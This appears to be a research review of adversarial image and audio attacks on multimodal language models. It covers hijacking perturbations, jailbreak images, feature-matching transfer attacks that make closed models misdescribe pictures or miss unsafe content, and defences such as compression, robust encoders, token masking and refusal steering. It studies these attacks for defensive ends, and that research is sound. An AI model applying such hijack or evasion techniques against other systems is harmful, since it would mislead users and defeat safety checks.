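Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured nearly the same quantity while studying how far text can be compressed. They optimised one vector for each text until a frozen model could predict at least 99% of the text's tokens, given the vector and the correct earlier tokens. With random words, a vector held 72 tokens in Pythia-410M and 139 in Pythia-1.4B, close to Fort's figures. The figures for Pythia-160M were further apart, at 65 tokens against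 Fort's 36.

Newer models could reproduce much more text from a single vector. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 792 tokens of random words, or 1,568 tokens from a book. Its vectors are longer than Pythia-410M's, but that explains only part of the difference. The information amounts Kuratov and colleagues report for random words imply that Pythia-410M needs about 26 input bits per stored bit, and Llama-3.1-8B about 14. So χ varies between models, and newer ones may give an attacker more control per embedding.

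### The same count for words

Fort also attacked Pythia-70M with ordinary tokens. He replaced the first tokens of a 40-token context one at a time, trying every entry in the vocabulary at each position and keeping the best. Controlling one output token took about eight input tokens.

One embedding therefore controls about 200 times as much output as one word token. But it also contains about 525 times as many bits, so each bit controls less output. The word attack needed 8.3 input bits per output bit, while the embedding attack needed 21.7. Fort thinks words may be more efficient because the model was trained to predict text from words, not from arbitrary vectors.

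The difference may also come from how he counted the bits. Each number in an embedding is stored in 16 bits, but the model may not respond to the least significant ones. If only about six of the 16 had any effect, the two attacks would be equally efficient.

On this measure, an attacker can exert far more control through one embedding than through one text token, but a long enough text could supply the same number of bits. This supports reading "no text equivalent" as "no text equivalent of the same length". However, Fort counted only how many arbitrary tokens an attacker can dictate. His count does not show whether some other text would have made LLaVA answer in Spanish, as altered images did.

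### Why an image's capacity does not predict success

The same arithmetic gives an upper limit for images. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, each value can take 17 levels, from 8 below the original to 8 above it, so the attacker has

150,528 × log₂17 ≈ 615,000 bits

A limit of 2/255 allows five levels for each pixel value, or about 350,000 bits in total. The true figure is slightly lower, because values near black or white have less room to change. Specifying a string of 20 tokens from LLaVA's vocabulary of 32,000 takes only about 300 bits. Even if each output bit required 20 input bits, the string would need about 6,000, less than a fiftieth of what the 2/255 limit allows.

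Bailey and colleagues' images never made LLaVA produce the chosen sentence when pixel values could change by at most 2/255, but they usually did at 4/255. Doubling the limit lets the changes carry only about 36% more bits, so a shortage of capacity can't explain the difference.

Other attackers have controlled LLaVA at 2/255. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), all 150 attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B succeeded at this budget, with 25 pictures for each of six target sentences. The task was easier because each picture had to work with only one prompt, and a reply counted as a success if it contained the target anywhere. The search was also long, and a shorter one succeeded much less often.

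The researchers then replaced LLaVA's image encoder with versions trained to give nearly the same output when someone slightly alters a picture. The same attack at 2/255 now failed every time. The attacker controlled as many bits as before, but those bits no longer changed the encoder's output enough for the attack to work. Fort had expected such training to change χ. However, in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), one of these encoders partly resisted targeted attacks at smaller budgets, but most attacks succeeded at 8/255.

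How much an image can control also depends on what it is optimised to do. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, tried to make Qwen3-VL describe a different picture from the one it received. An attack counted as successful only if the model named the new subject, confirmed that it was present and denied that the original subject was there. About 24% of images optimised to produce a description of the new subject succeeded with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Raising the budget to 16/255 made almost no difference, although the perturbation could then carry about 60% more bits.

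They then changed the objective, pushing each visual token towards the token at the same position in the target picture. The success rate rose to 38.2% at 4/255 and 72% at 16/255. At 2/255, the model confirmed that the new subject was present in 35.0% of cases, but the attack met all three conditions in only 8.7%. With video, where the attacker can alter many frames, 35.9% of attacks met all three conditions at 1/255. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar conclude that small budgets had seemed safe because the attacks were weak. Their attack is a content attack, so it does not show that an image can convey an instruction at these budgets.

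### Optimised text and images on the same model

Bailey and colleagues made the most direct comparison between the two routes. They used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), then the leading method for optimising text, to find 32 tokens to add to the end of every request. GCG uses gradients to suggest replacement tokens, tests many of the suggestions and keeps the best. Bailey and colleagues trained and tested the text on the same requests as the images:

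| Attack on LLaVA | Chosen string | Copying into a template | Answering harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised text | 13.5% | 0% | 82% |
| Image, 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% |
| Best image at any budget | 100% | 100% | 92% |

Text did nearly as well as images at overriding refusals, a task that allows many acceptable replies, and it did better than the image at 4/255. Text did much worse on the two tasks that required precise output.

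Scoring partly explains the gap for the chosen string. Most replies to the optimised text included the target sentence but counted as failures because they continued with extra tokens. Under the criterion in *Robust CLIP*, they would have counted as successes. The copying task is a clearer failure, since the model often produced pieces of the email command but did not fill it in correctly.

The text attack also had fewer possible inputs than the image attack. Bailey and colleagues used 32 tokens because they took that to be the number an image occupies in LLaVA. But LLaVA's encoder divides a 224×224-pixel image into 256 patches, and LLaVA normally makes one visual token from each. The 32 text tokens can carry about 480 bits, roughly a thousandth of what an image can carry when each pixel value may change by at most 4/255.

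Even so, 480 bits should be enough for a short English sentence. The attacker could probably fit an instruction to reply with only that sentence into 32 tokens. The comparison does not include such an instruction, though an ordinary prompt outperformed every image at instilling the false belief about the Eiffel Tower. The low score for optimised text may therefore reflect a weak search.

### Why images are easier to optimise

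The gradient can guide small changes to all of an image's pixels at once, but it poorly predicts the effect of swapping one word for another, so GCG has to test many candidate swaps.

Rando and colleagues estimated how this difference affects the computation an attack needs, using Chameleon-7B and the same objective for both kinds of attack. Each step of the image attack ran the model forwards and backwards once, while each step of the text attack ran it forwards 512 times. A successful image attack took about a third of the computation of a successful text attack. When they optimised a separate input for each harmful request, images succeeded on 71.3% of requests and text on 63.8%.

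The images succeeded more often than the text only when the replacement network was used instead of Chameleon's rounding step. With normal rounding, they succeeded less often than the text. This suggests that the images' advantage comes largely from having a smooth path to optimise along.

Searches for adversarial images can fail too. *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* reports that standard projected gradient descent could not make LLaVA produce exact sentences. A different optimiser succeeded in about 90% of trials across four models, although longer targets were harder. The paper also argues that images are inherently more powerful than text, because random noise in a picture changed the output probabilities more than replacing words with synonyms did. But synonyms are chosen to preserve meaning, so that test is weak evidence of what an attacker could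 do with freely chosen words.

### Better searches for text

*When control meets large language models* (2026), a review of control theory for these models, points out that the prompts researchers find give only a lower bound on what text can make a model output. Even short prompts can make a model produce many different outputs. In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), prompts of at most ten tokens could make a model produce the correct next token of a Wikipedia passage more than 97% of the time. This is easier than forcing a random token, because the correct one is often likely anyway.

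The lower bound has since risen. *Claudini* (2026) used AI coding agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to write and test new algorithms for optimising text. One task was to find 15 tokens that would make Qwen-2.5-7B output ten random tokens. The strongest existing method reached an average loss of 4.02 on new targets, or 2.45 after automatic tuning. Opus's best algorithm reached 0.26. If these are averages per token, as their size suggests, the probability of a typical target token rose from about 2% with the untuned method to 77%.

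The new algorithms also worked on a model trained to resist instructions hidden in untrusted text. The attacker added 20 tokens to that text to make the model answer "Hacked" instead of following the user's instruction. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the best new algorithms succeeded in all 50 tests, compared with 82% for the best tuned existing method. This result is stronger evidence about what text can control than the 13.5% on LLaVA, although one word is an easier target than a whole sentence.

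Another agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, started its search from text that already contained the ten target tokens, which fit within the 15 tokens available. It reached a loss of 0.04, lower than any of the new algorithms achieved. The researchers excluded this shortcut from their main comparison because they wanted better algorithms. But it shows that text can make a model output a string using only a few more tokens than the string contains, far fewer than the eight input tokens per output token that Fort's search needed.

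When the goal is to make the model output a chosen string, much of the apparent advantage of images over text came from weak methods of searching for adversarial text. It is less clear whether images have an advantage in the copying task, because nobody appears to have repeated it on LLaVA with the newer search algorithms, or compared the image with a plain written instruction to copy the user's request into the template.

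## Why do some perturbed images work on models they were never made for?

Image hijacks rarely work on models they were not made for. Schaeffer and colleagues found almost no transfer among more than 40 vision-language models. Yet since 2025, researchers have repeatedly fooled the leading closed models with images computed on public software. They slightly alter a photograph so that the closed model describes a different scene. These images may transfer better because they are content attacks, whereas the hijacks were behaviour attacks, but attackers also make the two kinds of image in different ways.

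### Moving one picture towards another

The attacks that reach closed models do not aim at particular words. The attacker chooses a source picture, which people will see, and a target picture, which the model should describe. The attacker then alters the source until several public image encoders give it nearly the same vectors as the target. In symbols, the attacker looks for the change δ that minimises

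Σₘ D( fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(x′) )

Here x is the source picture, x′ is the target picture, fₘ is one of the public encoders, and D measures how far apart two vectors are. No value in δ may exceed the perturbation budget ε. The sum includes neither the closed model nor any chosen reply. The attacker hopes that the closed model's encoder will also treat the altered source and the target as similar. Ziv and colleagues used the same principle on Qwen2-Audio, but they had access to the encoder they attacked.

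Zhao and colleagues introduced an attack of this kind, AttackVLM, in 2023, using CLIP and a related model. It has little effect on recent closed models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) found that it succeeded in at most 4% of trials on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. M-Attack, from 2025, added random cropping, so that many parts of the picture had to resemble the target. The M-Attack paper's title reports a success rate above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Cropping may help by favouring features that models recognise in any position, as seems to have happened with Bailey and colleagues' moving patches.

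### Results on closed models in 2026

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test on very recent models. The researchers matched groups of patches as well as whole pictures, and varied brightness and colour during the optimisation so that the match would survive such changes. In August 2026 they tried 1,000 pairs of pictures on each of five models. The attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, with rates of 55.7%, 61.4% and 59.6% on GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol and Terra, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

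Each attack was tested by asking the closed model to describe both the altered picture and the target in at most 25 words. GPT-4o then rated how similar the two descriptions were from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. GPT-4o was told to ignore fine details and to give scores above 0.5 only to descriptions of the same subject.

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested its method, O-Attack, in nearly the same way. O-Attack matches vectors from several late layers of each encoder, not just the last, and also uses captions of the two pictures. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's method, VISTA, covers parts of the source picture, checks how a model's description changes, and then concentrates the perturbation where it should matter most. One version uses an open model, Qwen3-VL, for this step and never queries the closed model while making the image.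 The other sends the closed model 121 queries per image.

| Attack | Models | Pairs per model | Similarity score needed | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1,000 | 0.5 | 66.7% |
| O-Attack | Ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 77.1% |
| VISTA, without queries | GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 0.3 | 79.3% |
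| VISTA, with queries | The same three models | 100 | 0.3 | 84.0% |

The averages in the table can't be used to rank the attacks, because the models and criteria differ. At least four of the ten models in the O-Attack test have public weights, although the attack did not use those weights. VISTA's threshold is also more lenient. On the scale that Jia and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a score between 0.3 and 0.5 means two descriptions share only a general theme. However, human raters agreed with VISTA's automated judgement in 93.7% of 300 cases.

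Different teams can get very different results with the same attack. M-Attack succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 9% of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's trials and 42.5% of Jia and colleagues' trials, even though the second team used the stricter threshold. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, the first team got 81% and the second got 30.9%. Details such as the choice of public encoders may matter as much as the attack's general design.

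Despite these differences, chance and lenient judging can't account for the main result. In tests by Jia and colleagues, an older attack averaged 0.1% on six closed models, while theirs averaged 75.0% with the same judge and the same 1,000 image pairs. Success also didn't require source and target pictures that were already much alike. On those six models, the average similarity between the two original pictures was 0.475 for successful attacks and 0.466 for failures.

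The 75.0% may be slightly high, because the researchers chose some of the attack's settings by trying them on the same six models. They later tested the five newer models with those settings, so the 66.7% is a fairer estimate of how the attack performs on an unfamiliar model.

All these figures are for a perturbation budget of 16/255. VISTA typically changed a pixel value by about 8 levels out of 255, and O-Attack by about 11. Smaller budgets reduced success. On six of the ten models, O-Attack succeeded in 81.4% of trials at 16/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255.

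Making a model describe a chosen scene is also much harder than making it describe the picture wrongly. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked four small open models using each model's own image encoder. With a perturbation budget of about 13/255, they spoiled at least 93% of descriptions but produced the target description in only 2% to 41% of trials, depending on the model. Their optimisation was short and simple, so a better attack might have done more. Still, access to the right encoder did not guarantee control, and an attack that only causes errors on other models would be weak evidence of shared meaning.

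### Similarity to the target is not enough

A closer match on the public encoders does not always give the attacker more control. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models that match pictures with captions. They found that more elaborate loss functions mainly improved attacks on the model used to compute the loss, with little or no gain on other models.

*GapAttack* (Sawai and Zhou, 2026) gives a geometric reason why a close match can fail even on systems that use the attacked encoder. The target was a short text, such as "A photo of a" followed by an object's name. Because of the modality gap, moving an altered picture closer to a text may also move it out of the region where pictures normally lie.

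To control this, they computed the average embedding of ordinary pictures and the average embedding of texts, and took the direction from the first to the second, written ĝ. They then maximised

f(x + δ) · t + λ ( t − f(x + δ) ) · ĝ

The first term rewards similarity to the target text's embedding t. Since t is fixed, the second term rewards a picture embedding that stays on the image side of the gap. The weight λ balances the two terms, and the researchers chose it so that altered pictures would lie about as far along ĝ as unaltered ones.

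They tested 350 photographs on two small captioning systems built on GPT-2. Adding the second term raised the success rate from 44.0% to 57.4% on one captioner and from 55.7% to 64.9% on the other. Replacing ĝ with a random direction made the attack worse than leaving out the second term. A simple classifier that picked the closest label chose the target 100% of the time with or without the term. The captioners had learned from embeddings of real pictures, which probably explains why they worked better with altered embeddings that stayed in the same region.

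This helps explain why Bailey and colleagues had so little success when they pushed visual tokens towards the embeddings of a sentence. An embedding can move closer to a text without gaining the text's effect. Matching another picture largely avoids the problem, because the target already lies on the image side. O-Attack does use captions, but rewards similarity to the target's caption minus similarity to the source's caption. The subtraction should mostly cancel whatever all captions share, including their position across the gap. Without the captions, O-Attack's average success on six models fell from 81.4% to 64.2%.

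*GapAttack* tested only small systems whose encoder the attacker knew. It used a large perturbation budget, 32/255, and counted a caption as a success if the target was among the ten labels, out of 1,000, closest to the caption. Sawai and Zhou did not test closed models, so their result shows that position relative to the gap can matter, but not how much it matters for GPT or Claude.

### Why these attacks do not contradict the theory

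*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* argues that image attacks transfer poorly because they behave like attacks on a model's internal vectors, which point in different directions in different models. The successes on closed models seem to contradict this. But matching two pictures depends on how similar their vectors are, not on which way the vectors point. If one encoder's vectors are a rotated copy of another's, then for any two pictures with vectors a and b,

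cos( Qa, Qb ) = cos( a, b )

where Q is the rotation. An altered source that matches the target in the first encoder therefore matches it equally well in the second. A fixed vector added directly to the internal representation has no such protection, which is why soft prompts fail in unrelated models.

Nie and colleagues found that real encoders arrange pictures in similar ways, though they are not exact rotations of one another. On 1,000 captioned photographs, they compared two public CLIP encoders with the image encoders in LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL-3.5, using a similarity measure that ignores rotation. The most similar layers were not always the last ones, so O-Attack matches several late layers. The comparison used only ordinary photographs, so the evidence that the encoders also arrange altered ones similarly comes from the attack's success on other models.

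The jailbreak images that Schaeffer and colleagues tested also worked through pixels, so using pixels is not enough to make an attack transfer. Their loss rewarded any change that made one model's projector and language model produce the chosen words. Such a change could produce vectors that no ordinary picture does, and nothing in training makes different models respond to those vectors in the same way. Feature matching instead aims for vectors close to those of a real photograph. Each model has learned to describe such photographs, so its own projector can turn the matching vectors into suitable visual tokens.

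The attacker's objective therefore seems to matter more than the number of models the attacker uses. With only one public encoder, O-Attack succeeded in 60.0% of trials on six commercial models, and with three it succeeded in 81.4%. Schaeffer and colleagues' images failed on new models even when optimised on eight complete vision-language models.

Jia and colleagues' ablation results also suggest that the transferable part of the perturbation is content that many models recognise. On a smaller set of 100 pairs, their attack succeeded in 85.5% of trials, but in 67.5% without the changes in brightness and colour. A perturbation that still works after those changes is less likely to depend on a quirk of one encoder. When Nie and colleagues amplified O-Attack's perturbations for three pairs of pictures, they also found outlines resembling objects in the target, though three examples are too few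 to show how common this is.

### Changing the data or hiding an instruction

Most of these results fit the distinction Bailey and colleagues draw between changing the data in an image and hiding instructions in it. Many models represent street markets in similar ways, so if several encoders represent an image as a street market, a closed model may represent it that way too. But no obvious picture means "copy the user's request into an email command", so an attacker seeking that behaviour usually has to optimise through the complete model.

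But the distinction does not fully explain when attacks transfer, because the content and behaviour attacks differed in method as well as aim. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar's results on Qwen3-VL show that the method matters even when the aim stays the same. However, they had full access to the model, so this was not a test of transfer. Behaviour attacks can also transfer to some extent, as Cui and colleagues' jailbreak images did, but those images contained text-like shapes.

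Recognisable content may therefore matter more than whether the attacker wants a false description or a change in behaviour. No study seems to have tested this directly by trying both methods for each aim, with the same models and perturbation budget throughout.

A false description can change a model's decisions without conveying an instruction. Nie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to check pictures for four kinds of unsafe content. The attack reduced the share of unsafe pictures detected from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. The models explained their decisions by describing harmless scenes. They were still doing the user's task, but with false information about the picture. An attacker can exploit this whenever a model's next action depends on what a picture shows.

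### Could a perturbation convey a written command?

An image can contain a written command, such as text on a sign. An attacker might therefore perturb a harmless photograph so that its features match those of an image containing a command, and a closed model might respond as though the command were there. This would work only if the model acts on commands in images and the perturbation conveys the command accurately enough.

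Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026), in *PHANTOM*, provide evidence that models do act on writing in pictures. They built a collection of 47,524 attacks on vision-language models, each a picture paired with a text prompt, and tried 1,100 attacks of each kind on several closed models. An automated classifier judged whether the replies were harmful. The five kinds of attack use very different pictures:

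| Picture, and name of the attack | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with an optimised perturbation (BAP) | 49.1% | 38.7% | 38.4% |
| Generated picture related to the request (IDEATOR) | 37.8% | 26.1% | 52.6% |
| Disguised writing (MML) | 84.6% | 14.6% | 43.4% |
| Flowchart containing writing (FC Attack) | 71.4% | 67.5% | 37.0% |
| Writing alongside unrelated photographs (CS-DJ) | 83.2% | 78.5% | 66.2% |

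Only BAP uses an adversarial perturbation in the sense used here. The attacker optimises a photograph on an open model to make agreeable replies more likely, then has another language model reword the harmful request to hide its purpose. Gallivanone and colleagues did not report how often the same prompts worked with unaltered photographs. The rewording could account for most or all of BAP's success, so its scores on closed models do not contradict the finding that image jailbreaks rarely transfer.

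The success rate of the same BAP samples also varied widely between versions of the same model. It rose from 15.9% of trials on GPT-5.4 to 49.1% on GPT-5.5, and from 7.9% on Claude Opus 4.6 to 38.7% on Claude Opus 4.8. The scores may therefore depend largely on how readily each version answers a disguised request.

Gallivanone and colleagues conclude that models share weaknesses, and the attacks that use writing support this. But these attacks can transfer because all the models can read, just as a typed sentence does. Their success also varies widely, and disguised writing works far less often on Claude Opus 4.8 than on GPT-5.5. The tests show that closed models can act on requests written in a picture, though every picture came with a text prompt that often told the model what to do with the writing.

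It is much less certain that a perturbation can convey such writing. Feature matching seems to convey the target's general subject better than its details. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy chose three keywords for each target and tested the version of VISTA that makes no queries. The closed models' descriptions included or implied at least one keyword in 73% to 88% of trials, but all three appeared in only 10% to 19%. Some descriptions of the original target might also have missed a keyword, so these figures do not measure the loss of detail exactly.

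A description can miss several details and still count as a success, but an order with several words missing may be useless. A familiar sign with one word on it might be easier to convey than a sentence. These feature-matching studies used ordinary photographs as targets and did not test whether a closed model would read or obey an order that appeared only in the perturbation. If a model did obey such an order, the attack would work through hidden words, and typing those words should have a similar effect.

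### Shared meaning without a shared code

The transfer results are good evidence that separately built models interpret images in similar ways. People may not notice the pattern that conveys the target, but the models describe its content in ordinary words. In this respect, the pattern resembles the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found in image classifiers.

A shared code without words would be a perturbation that gave unrelated models the same instruction without making them perceive writing or a meaningful scene. Schlarmann and Hein's delayed stock recommendation would be a useful test for one. If one image made several unrelated closed models recommend the chosen stock while they still described the picture correctly and found no writing in it, hidden content would be a much weaker explanation. The feature-matching attacks do not provide this evidence, because they succeed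 only when the model describes the wrong picture.

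## Does control survive compression, re-recording and defences?

Images and recordings often change on their way from the attacker to the model. Websites recompress pictures, messaging apps convert voice notes, and speech may pass through a loudspeaker and a microphone. An attack that can't survive these changes is less of a practical threat. Knowing which changes stop an attack also helps show what the perturbation contains. Hidden writing or speech should survive any change that leaves ordinary writing or speech easy to understand, while finely tuned pixel values may not.

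### Noise and compression on images

Bailey and colleagues added random noise to each pixel of images that made LLaVA produce their chosen sentence. In a separate test, they saved the images as JPEGs at various quality settings. JPEG compression discards detail that people hardly notice, and a faint perturbation is mostly such detail.

Images made with larger perturbation budgets withstood more noise. The moving patches, some of which contained readable words, withstood high levels of both noise and compression. Fixed patches were easier to disrupt even though their pixels could also take any value, so the strength of the changes doesn't fully explain why the moving patches were more robust. The moving patches that worked were also larger, which may be part of the reason.

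Zhang and colleagues ran similar tests on images that gave MiniGPT-4's answers a positive or negative spin. They tried JPEG compression, random Gaussian noise and DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then uses an image-generating model to rebuild a clean version. They also made visible patches using Bailey and colleagues' moving-patch technique. The figures below give the percentage of positive replies to images meant to produce a positive spin, then the percentage of negative replies to images meant to produce a negative one. Unaltered photographs produced 18% positive and 16% negative replies.

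| Treatment | Perturbation over the whole picture | Visible patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 / 33 | 54 / 33 |
| JPEG compression | 23 / 10 | 52 / 26 |
| Gaussian noise | 66 / 32 | 55 / 32 |
| DiffPure | 23 / 11 | 25 / 18 |

JPEG compression reduced the effect of the whole-picture perturbations to roughly the level seen with unaltered photographs, but the patches kept most of their effect. DiffPure stopped nearly all attacks of both kinds.

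In Zhang and colleagues' results, with Gaussian noise added, the share of negative replies barely changed and the share of positive replies rose from 44% to 66%. This contradicts their statement that the noise blocked the original attack too. They give no results for noise added to unaltered photographs, so the noise itself may have made the replies more positive.

The JPEG results suggest that the spin depended on fine detail in the image. This is evidence against hidden writing large enough for a person to read, which would usually survive compression. The image could still work as a soft prompt, because fine detail can produce vectors that act as an instruction to the language model.

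### Compressed and re-recorded sound

The attack in *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* makes models give harmful replies to a recording of someone asking about the weather. The researchers converted finished recordings in several common ways, without optimising them again, and tested them on three models. The table gives the attack success rates by the StrongREJECT measure. Each rate comes from 23 requests, so one request changes it by about four percentage points.

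| Treatment | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Phi-4-Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 78.3% | 69.6% |
| Noise with a hundredth of the recording's energy | 30.4% | 52.2% | 73.9% |
| AAC, 128 kbps | 65.2% | 69.6% | 56.5% |
| MP3, 128 kbps | 26.1% | 34.8% | 69.6% |
| MP3, 32 kbps | 21.7% | 30.4% | 43.5% |
| Resampling to 8 kHz | 13.0% | 17.4% | 43.5% |

Ordinary MP3 conversion cut the attack's success by more than two-thirds on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B but did not reduce it on Phi-4-Multimodal. AAC, another common format, reduced the attack's success on Qwen much less at the same bit rate. Whether an attack survives can therefore depend on which format an app converts the audio to and which model receives it.

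Resampling to 8 kHz removes all sound above 4 kHz, much as a telephone line does, but people can still follow speech. If the Qwen attacks had relied on clear hidden speech, they should have survived better. They may have depended on high frequencies or on precise details of the waveform. The attack on Phi-4 was more robust, but it did not necessarily contain speech, since a wordless pattern can also be robust.

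The researchers did not play these recordings through a loudspeaker. Gupta and colleagues tested nine of their own recordings, which they had made to draw toxic replies from SALMONN. They played them through a loudspeaker and re-recorded them on an iPhone in a quiet room. The average success rate dropped from 30.0% to 12.8%. Unoptimised random noise had succeeded in 8% of trials, so re-recording removed more than three-quarters of the perturbations' advantage over noise.

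Other treatments had less effect. Removing noise with standard software lowered the average success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and silencing short segments lowered it by 7.2. Removing frequencies outside a chosen band raised it by 1.5 points, a change too small to mean much.

The inaudible perturbation of the boy's question about mountains was especially fragile. Its success rate fell from 56.7% to about 13% after re-recording, while the version with no limit on the changes fell from 33.3% to about 17%. For the song, however, the unlimited version lost a larger share of its success than the quiet one. Louder perturbations therefore did not consistently survive re-recording better.

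Attacks can survive being played through a loudspeaker. Sadasivan and colleagues designed their noises for playback, and the noises worked in all ten trials. The losses Gupta and colleagues found may therefore be due more to how they made their recordings than to a limit on audio attacks.

### Could heavy compression be enough?

Heavily compressing every image before a model receives it is an intuitive defence. A chatbot suggesting plants for a garden doesn't need to see every leaf, and people with poor eyesight can discuss their surroundings without difficulty. Compression designed around human vision could discard most of the detail people don't notice, and with it most of the room to hide a perturbation.

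Shrinking an image does not always prevent control. Many models already work with small pictures, and attackers can still control LLaVA, which reduces every image to about 224 by 224 pixels. Compression also does little against a visible patch, as the MiniGPT-4 results show. Defences often weaken when an attacker optimises against them.

How much a defence harms normal use also depends on what people use the model for. Heavy compression might suit a gardening assistant, because a blurred garden is still recognisable, but not an assistant that reads invoices or computer screens, where blurring may change a number. *Localize and Neutralize* found that DiffPure stopped all the image hijacks in its tests but distorted writing in ordinary pictures. When asked to add the prices of two bottles of wine, Qwen2-VL gave the correct total of $249.98 from the original picture, but answered $233.98 after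 DiffPure had rebuilt it. DiffPure also raised the average response time from 3.3 to 7.2 seconds.

### Encoders that resist small changes

Compression and DiffPure change the input and leave the model as it is. Adversarial training changes the encoder instead. *Robust CLIP*, whose encoders stopped every attack on LLaVA at a budget of 2/255, used this approach. For each training picture x, the method looks for the perturbation δ that does the most damage:

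max ‖ f(x + δ) − f₀(x) ‖², with no value in δ larger than ε

Here f is the encoder being trained and f₀ is the original. The method then adjusts f to reduce this distance. The finished encoder still gives nearly the original vectors for ordinary pictures, so developers can swap it in without retraining the language model.

This success came without changing LLaVA's language model, which the right vectors could presumably still steer as easily as before. At these budgets, control therefore depends on an encoder that turns tiny differences between pictures into large differences between visual tokens.

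The protection is limited: most attacks on one of these encoders succeeded at 8/255 in later tests. Progress on simpler models has also been slow. Bailey and colleagues point out that the best accuracy under attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10's small photographs rose only from 65.88% to 70.69% between October 2020 and August 2023.

Robust training also tends to make models less accurate on ordinary inputs. Zhang and colleagues say this loss is especially large in multimodal models. They wrote in 2025 that little of the research on robust training had been applied to real language models, whether commercial products or research prototypes, and suggested this loss as one reason.

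### Removing a few visual tokens

A defence can also act between the encoder and the language model. *Localize and Neutralize* took an image that made Qwen2-VL produce a chosen sentence and replaced short runs of its visual tokens with zeros. This made no difference in most positions but stopped the attack in a few narrow stretches, even though the attacker had altered the whole picture.

To find the important tokens, the defence gives each visual token eⱼ a score:

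sⱼ = ‖ ∇ₑⱼ ‖h‖ ‖

Here h is the language model's final internal vector just before it generates the first word of its reply, and ‖h‖ is the vector's length. The score measures how much a small change to the token would change this length. The defence sets the highest-scoring 5% of visual tokens to zero before the model generates its reply.

The paper proves that these scores rank tokens in nearly the same order as the attacker's loss would, assuming that the direction in which h influences the rest of the attacker's sentence is close to the direction of h. Because of this assumption, the experiments are better evidence for the method than the proof is.

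The researchers repeated two of Bailey and colleagues' tasks on Qwen2-VL. These are the attack success rates without and with the defence:

| Image | Chosen sentence | Copying the request into a command |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of 16/255 | 100% → 2.7% | 67.3% → 0% |
| Budget of 32/255 | 100% → 0.9% | 100% → 0% |
| No limit | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Fixed patch, 100 pixels wide | 100% → 0% | 97.3% → 0% |
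| Moving patch, 320 pixels wide | 48.2% → 13.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Moving patch, 400 pixels wide | 9.1% → 2.7% | 41.8% → 1.8% |

In one published example, a user asks for multiplication questions. The undefended model tells the user to download a guide, but the defended model writes the questions, so the defence removed the control without stopping the model from following the user's request.

The copying result is especially useful because this task requires the model to process new text from the user. Control over that process seems to depend on a small share of the visual tokens. This would fit with the image acting as a soft prompt, since even one directly optimised vector can have a large effect on a language model. But a concentrated effect could also come from hidden content in one part of the picture, or from a quirk of the model. Reading the removed tokens with a tool such as LatentLens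 might help distinguish these explanations.

When the attacker's sentence began with the same word the model would have used anyway, 24.6% of attacks succeeded despite the defence, compared with 0.9% when the first words differed. The defence cut the success rate of attacks with Cui and colleagues' transferable jailbreak images from 71.5% to 7.9%.

Masking the tokens adds little time, raising the average response from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds. It also reduces ordinary performance, evidently because some tokens that matter to an attacker also matter to an honest user. The paper's main text describes almost no loss, but an appendix shows that Qwen2-VL's score on MM-Vet, a general test of vision-language models, fell from 62.3 to 56.8. On a test that requires finding very small objects in large pictures, accuracy fell from 67.6% to 61.8%.

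### Steering the language model towards refusal

Some defences change the language model's internal activations rather than its input embeddings. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method for audio-language models. The method aims to make a model refuse harmful spoken requests without refusing harmless ones that sound similar.

They first played harmful requests to the model with and without the typed sentence "I cannot assist with that." At each layer, they subtracted the average activation without the sentence from the average with it. The difference, v, is a direction associated with refusal.

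Adding v to the model's activations can also make it refuse harmless requests. To reduce this problem, Lin and colleagues found the ten directions in which activations for safe requests varied most, placed them in a matrix U, and removed those directions from v:

v⊥ = (I − UUᵀ) v

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. While the model answers, the defence replaces each activation h with h + 0.1 v⊥.

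On Qwen2-Audio, the share of harmful spoken requests that succeeded fell from 51.6% to 10.8%, while the average score on a general audio test hardly changed (7.43 to 7.53 out of 10). Success rates fell less on some other models, from 42.0% to 31.2% on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and from 34.0% to 30.0% on Voxtral-Mini.

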